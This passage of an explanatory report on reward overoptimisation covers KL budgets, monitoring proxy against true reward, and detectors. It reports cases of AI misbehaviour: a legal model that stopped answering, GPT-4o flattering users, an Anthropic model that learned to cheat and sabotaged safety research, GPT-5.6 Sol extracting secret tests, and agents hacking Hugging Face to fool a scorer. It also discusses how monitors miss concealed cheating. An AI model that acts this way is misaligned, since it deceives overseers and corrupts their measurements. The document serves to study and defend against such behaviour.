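2. Use the number of training comparisons to calculate a rough upper limit on the KL. With 50,000 comparisons and a p between 0.001 and 0.01, ln(1 + 2pM) is between 4.6 and 6.9. This limit assumes that the labels reflect the true reward. If trainees supplied them, it applies only to the gain in what trainees prefer.

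3. Measure the true gain with best-of-n, which requires no training. The developers draw 256 lessons for each of several hundred topics, and the teachers judge the lessons that the proxy would pick from the first 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. On the earlier example curve, the gains for the last four are 0.64, 0.90, 0.99 and 1.00 standard deviations. With 400 judgements at each n, the difference between two of these gains has a standard error of about 0.07. The teachers couldn't distinguish 64 drafts from 256, and the developers should choose the smaller number.

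4. Use best-of-n in the finished tutor if it improves the lessons enough and the school can afford the extra drafts. Otherwise, begin reinforcement learning, preferably with a cautious ensemble score and a small penalty. The first thorough check should come when the average proxy score reaches the level of the chosen best-of-n, because the two methods are more comparable by proxy score than by KL.

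5. Save the policy at regular intervals and have the teachers judge samples from each version. Without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so equal numbers of steps correspond to roughly equal increases in d. If two versions score about the same, keep the earlier one.

6. Before going further, collect new comparisons of the current policy's lessons and retrain the reward model. Then measure its correlation with the teachers' judgements again, and set a new budget with the current policy as the reference.

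Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of this last step. If α and β stay the same and distances add across rounds, dividing a total distance d into k rounds with fresh labels raises the gain by βd ln k. In the worked case, two rounds covering a total distance of 4.06 would raise the gain from 1.01 to about 1.72 standard deviations. They didn't test this prediction, and they expect it to fail if the rounds become too short. The formula also holds only if each round's reward model is as good as the first. If the developers can collect only 50,000 comparisons in total, two rounds of 25,000 would probably raise β in each round and so reduce the benefit.

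## Detecting overoptimisation in training and after release

The estimates behind an optimisation budget may be wrong, and the tutor will be used with pupils and topics that no test covered. The developers therefore need a way to detect a fall in the true reward, both during training and once the tutor is in classrooms, because the proxy score can't show it.

### What to watch

The most direct way to detect overoptimisation is to measure the true reward on fresh outputs, for example by having experienced teachers mark lessons from each saved version of the tutor. If these marks vary as much as the yearly test marks do, a sample of 100 lessons per version could easily miss a real fall of 3 marks in the average, while 400 would usually reveal it.

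Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 checks have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Developers can respond to a first alarm by pausing the run and collecting more labels.

The same labels show the correlation between the proxy and the true reward across the current outputs. A fall in this correlation may mean that the policy has found outputs that the proxy overrates, but it can also have a harmless cause. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus an independent error, and true quality and the error each have a variance of 1. The correlation is then 0.71. If training makes the lessons more alike, so that the variance of true quality drops to 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.45 even though the proxy's errors are no larger.

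The correlation can also stay high while the true reward falls. Able pupils do well on both the quiz and the yearly test whichever version of the tutor teaches them, so the two marks are correlated among each version's pupils. But further training can still raise the average quiz mark and lower the average test mark, so the developers have to track both averages as well as the correlation.

Developers can detect some warning signs without expert labels. A program can measure how long the lessons are and count how many contain a worked example or end with a question for the pupil. If any of these figures changes suddenly, the developers can use the change to choose which lessons the teachers should read next, though it doesn't prove that the lessons are worse.

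### A legal model that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) tried several such measures on Qwen3-8B, an open language model that they had deliberately trained on a bad reward. The model answered yes-or-no legal questions from 16 tasks. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. Sahoo and Shenk also recorded whether the answers were right throughout training, but didn't use this in the reward.

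| Measure, on 320 new questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, as a share of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses that gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, as a share of answers given | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |

The model mostly stopped answering. The third row is weak evidence that it could still reason about law, because the figure after training is based on about 35 answers. On a smaller test set, the same figure fell from 54.2% to 20.0%.

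Many responses probably ran out of space before reaching the answer. The instructions told the model to put its answer on the last line, but the software cut every response off at 256 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, more than fit within the limit, and responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training. Sahoo and Shenk say that they can't yet distinguish this explanation from a learned preference for not committing, but that a test with a higher limit would.

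They also prove that never answering is an optimal response to a reward of this kind. The proof is weaker than it sounds, because it assumes that adding an answer doesn't change the count of citations, jargon or words. Under that assumption, a long response gets the same reward whether or not it ends with an answer. The proof therefore shows that the model loses no reward by not answering. The pressure in training to leave out the answer comes from the length limit.

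Sahoo and Shenk calculated four measures:

- **Rolling correlation.** The correlation between the training reward and correctness, over a moving window of 128, stayed near zero and ended at −0.02. With 128 pairs, chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.09, so the final value is indistinguishable from zero.
- **Regret gap.** This is the gain in the training reward minus α times the gain in the true reward. The constant α comes from the first tenth of training, when the two rewards are supposed to move together. The gap ended at about 1.1.
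- **A score for lawyerly style.** This rose from 0.84 to 0.98 out of 1, and after training nearly every response scored close to the maximum whether it was right or wrong.
- **A citation check.** All 12 case names found in one set of responses passed, but the check required little more than that each party's name had at least three letters.

The style score failed because it depended mainly on length, which the training reward also favoured. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a monitor must be structurally independent of the reward it monitors. The citation check was more independent but too weak, because only a search of a legal database could show whether *Boxx v. Long*, which appeared five times, was a real case.

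The two rewards were already diverging during the period meant to calibrate the regret gap. Accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50.0% at step 15 to 44.0% at step 30 and 33.3% at step 45, all within the first tenth of the 476 steps. Held-out accuracy gave a clearer and earlier warning than the regret gap.

The correctness score also hid much of the collapse. A right answer counted as 1, a wrong one as −1 and a missing one as 0. Before training, 50.0% of responses were right and 40.0% wrong, for an average of 0.10. Afterwards, 7.2% were right and 3.7% wrong, for an average of 0.035. A developer watching only this average would have seen a slight decline, but reading 20 responses would have revealed a large drop in the share containing an answer, which fell by 79 percentage points.

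The experiment used one model, one random seed and a reward that would be unrealistic for a law firm, so it doesn't show how often such collapses happen. It does show the value of recording missing answers separately from wrong ones.

### Sudden drops as systems become more capable

In the best-known study of how capability affects reward hacking, Pan and colleagues (2022) built nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks. They varied the size of the policy's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and in some tasks they also varied the length of training, the precision of the policy's actions or the quality of its observations. With five of the nine proxies, larger networks eventually earned less true reward.

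| Task | True objective | Proxy | Sudden drop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes and gentle acceleration | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes |
| Traffic | The same | Average speed instead of commute time | Yes |
| Traffic | The same | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes |
| Pandemic | Health, economy and political cost | Omits political cost | Yes |
| Blood glucose | Low cost to the patient | Health risk only | No |

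Pan and colleagues call the sudden drops phase transitions. In one traffic task, the policy drives a car that has to join a busy road. Small networks learned to merge with little disruption, but larger ones stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. Suppose the 20 cars on the main road travel at 90 km/h if the car stops and 84 km/h if it merges, and that the merging car averages 70 km/h. The proxy reward, average speed over all 21 cars, is then 83.3 km/h for merging and 85.7 km/h for stopping, so it is higher when the driver never reaches their destination.

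The pandemic policies changed in a less obvious way. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals filled up, which kept both infections and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because people may resent strict rules when they see no sign of an epidemic. In the glucose task, larger networks gave more insulin, which reduced the patient's risk but cost more than it saved in hospital visits. A patient with good insurance might well prefer that treatment, so whether this is reward hacking depends on whose objective is used to judge it.

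Greater capability sometimes increased the true reward along with the proxy. In one version of the game Riverraid, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned more of both rewards, although some policies exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over 30 runs of each policy. It was positive in most tasks, even for policies that had learned to exploit the proxy. Because each correlation is calculated within one policy's runs, it can remain positive while a better optimiser of the proxy lowers the average true reward.

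Overoptimisation was even harder to detect when capability increased in the other ways. When Pan and colleagues gave the traffic policy finer control over acceleration, the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell. More testing for infections had a similar but smaller effect in the pandemic task. A developer comparing the proxy scores of two versions would have seen no reason to investigate.

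### Why trends from weaker systems can mislead

Suppose the tutor's developers train models with 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters, and their pupils average 62, 64 and 66 on the yearly test. The trend of two points per doubling predicts 68 for a model with 8 billion. But if that model is the first that can guess tomorrow's quiz questions from past quizzes, it may switch to teaching those questions, and the yearly average may fall to 57. The smaller models' results contain no information about this strategy because none of those models could carry it out.

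Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends isn't enough to ensure safety. They mark the thresholds on their graphs but have no formula for predicting the next one. Their benchmark contains only 10 to 23 policies per task, so some of the drops might look more gradual if it included more intermediate sizes. But the change from merging to stopping is a real change of strategy, and testing more sizes wouldn't have made it easier to foresee.

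Later findings only partly agree. In OpenAI's experiments, policy size made little difference to when overoptimisation began. But Wang and colleagues argue from a survey of published cases that exploitation escalates as models improve. On their account, models first exploit surface features such as length and flattery, then learn to fabricate reasoning, manipulate the judge and finally tamper with tests or logs. This is a classification rather than a measurement, so it doesn't establish when a given model will reach the next stage. It does suggest that a monitor designed to catch one model's exploits may miss new ones in its successor.

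Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward. They compared an unknown policy with a small policy that people had checked and trusted, measuring how differently the two would act in the same situations. The table shows how often each of two detectors rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

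| Task and type of error in the proxy | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic merge, wrong weights | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Traffic merge, too narrow a scope | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Traffic merge, wrong quantity | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, wrong quantity | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Neither detector works well everywhere, and a developer would have to pick one before knowing which kind of failure to expect. A policy that differs greatly from a trusted one may also be an improvement. These detectors can help developers decide which policies people should examine, but they can't replace that examination.

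### Training on a check or keeping it in reserve

Developers will be tempted to add a good check to the reward. Pan and colleagues suggest using a detector to remove unwanted behaviour, but warn that the policy would then be optimised against the detector too. Developers can instead keep the check out of training and use it only to accept or reject the finished policy. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* calls separating training data from test data perhaps the most important rule in machine learning.

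Bayes' rule makes the choice clearer. Call a trained policy sound if it really does what the developers want. Then

odds that a policy is sound, if it passes = (P(pass if sound) / P(pass if unsound)) × odds that it was sound before the check

The forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* uses this rule to argue for keeping the check out of training. Suppose one training method in ten produces a sound policy, and the check passes 90% of sound policies and 10% of unsound ones. The odds before the check are 1 to 9, and passing multiplies them by 9, so a policy that passes has a 50% chance of being sound. On average, the developers need between five and six attempts to get one that passes.

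If they train on the check instead, and an unsound policy needs only a small change to pass, training will probably make that change. Every policy then passes, the ratio is 1, and the chance that a policy is sound remains 10%. The post compares this with looking for a French speaker by asking people to translate one phrase. If you stop strangers in the street, those who can translate it probably speak French. If you first put up a poster offering a million pounds for the translation, most people who come will have looked it up.

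But training on a check can also produce more sound policies, and this gain may outweigh the damage to the check. The first two rows below give the post's figures, and the other two are added examples.

| Use of the check | Sound before the check | Sound policies that pass | Unsound policies that pass | Sound among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In reserve | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| In training, easily evaded | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
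| In training, large real improvement | 60% | 95% | 80% | 64% |
| In training, small real improvement | 30% | 95% | 80% | 34% |

In the third row, the check has become almost useless, but a policy that passes is more likely to be sound than in the first row, and the developers need only about 1.1 attempts. In the fourth row, training on the check triples the share of sound policies but is still the worse choice. Whether to train on the check depends mainly on whether it is easier for a policy to pass by becoming sound or by exploiting flaws in the check. Developers who can do only one training run also have less reason to hold the check back from training, because they could use it to detect a failed run but couldn't train again.

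The case for reserving the check depends on each attempt having an independent chance of success, and a commenter on the post objected that success is probably correlated across methods. Suppose there is an even chance that a fifth of the methods work and an even chance that none do, so that the average is still one in ten. Developers who keep trying until something passes will eventually get a pass in either case. The policy that passes is sound 69% of the time if some methods work and never if none do, or only 35% of the time overall. A long series of failures should therefore make the developers doubt the policy that finally passes.

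Developers can combine the two approaches in the legal model. Rewarding the model for including an answer works well, because the easiest way to earn that reward is to give one. Sahoo and Shenk recommend penalising missing answers, asking for the answer first, and ending the reward for length before the response reaches its limit. Developers can also reward correct answers, but then they need separate questions to check the result. For the tutor, they can include some teachers' judgements in the reward as long as the judgements held in reserve come from different teachers and cover different topics.

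METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reports in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI does not train against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This reduces the pressure on the model to conceal its intentions, so the reasoning remains more useful as evidence.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

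Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. The honest reply scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66, if ratings have 20% of the weight, but the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, if they have 40%. Two changes that each moved 20% of the weight to ratings would look safe when tested separately, but together they would reverse the order.

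Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those required for release measured flattery. Users in a small trial also seemed to like it. Such trials rely on ratings, preferences and usage, so this one probably shared the error in the new reward. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users' response was positive.

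The release finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the company had seen that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for flattery before each release and to be willing to block a release because of testers' doubts, even when the metrics are good.

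The biased reward is a suspected cause of GPT‑4o's sycophancy, and the only source is OpenAI. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, and its longer account calls its own explanation an early assessment. OpenAI could test this explanation by repeating the training without the ratings and comparing the results, but it has not reported doing so.

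### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

Anthropic provided stronger evidence about cause in November 2025, from an experiment rather than a released product. Its researchers gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from the company's real training programme that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that earned no reward, including attempts to sabotage AI safety research. Because the researchers set up the flawed rewards themselves, they could show that learning to exploit them led to the wider misbehaviour. The experiment provides less evidence about how often this happens when nobody has told the model how to cheat.

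To explain such results, Wang and colleagues suggest that a model that learns several shortcuts may also learn a more general strategy of treating the evaluator as separate from the task and trying to satisfy it. If so, removing shortcuts one at a time could leave that strategy in place.

### A measurement that cheating made unreliable

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how exploitation can spoil the measurement of a system's abilities. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). The tests include more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

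The model often exploited faults in the tests or used forbidden methods. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

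| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR considers none of the three ways of handling cheating attempts a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Excluding the attempts removes all the data for several informative long tasks. Developers who report a single score should therefore also report how many attempts involved cheating and how they treated those attempts.

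METR doesn't trace the cheating to a training reward, and notes that the wording of the tasks and prompts can also affect it. A biased reward is therefore a plausible but undemonstrated cause here. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so visible, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more if a later model showed much less misbehaviour. Suppose one model cheats in 10% of its attempts and the monitor catches 80% of those, so the developers see a rate of 8%. If the next model cheats in 20% of its attempts but the monitor catches only 10% of those, they see a rate of 2% and may think the problem has nearly gone. To tell improvement from concealment, they would need to know how often the monitor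 misses cheating, which they could estimate, for instance, by planting known examples or having people examine random attempts in full.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR and reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents worked together for days to trick the test's scorer into accepting cheats. It was still unclear afterwards whether training had taught them to pursue scores in this way. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to establish whether such behaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. To make this possible, developers would have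 to keep their reward records and intermediate versions of their models, and give the investigators access to them.
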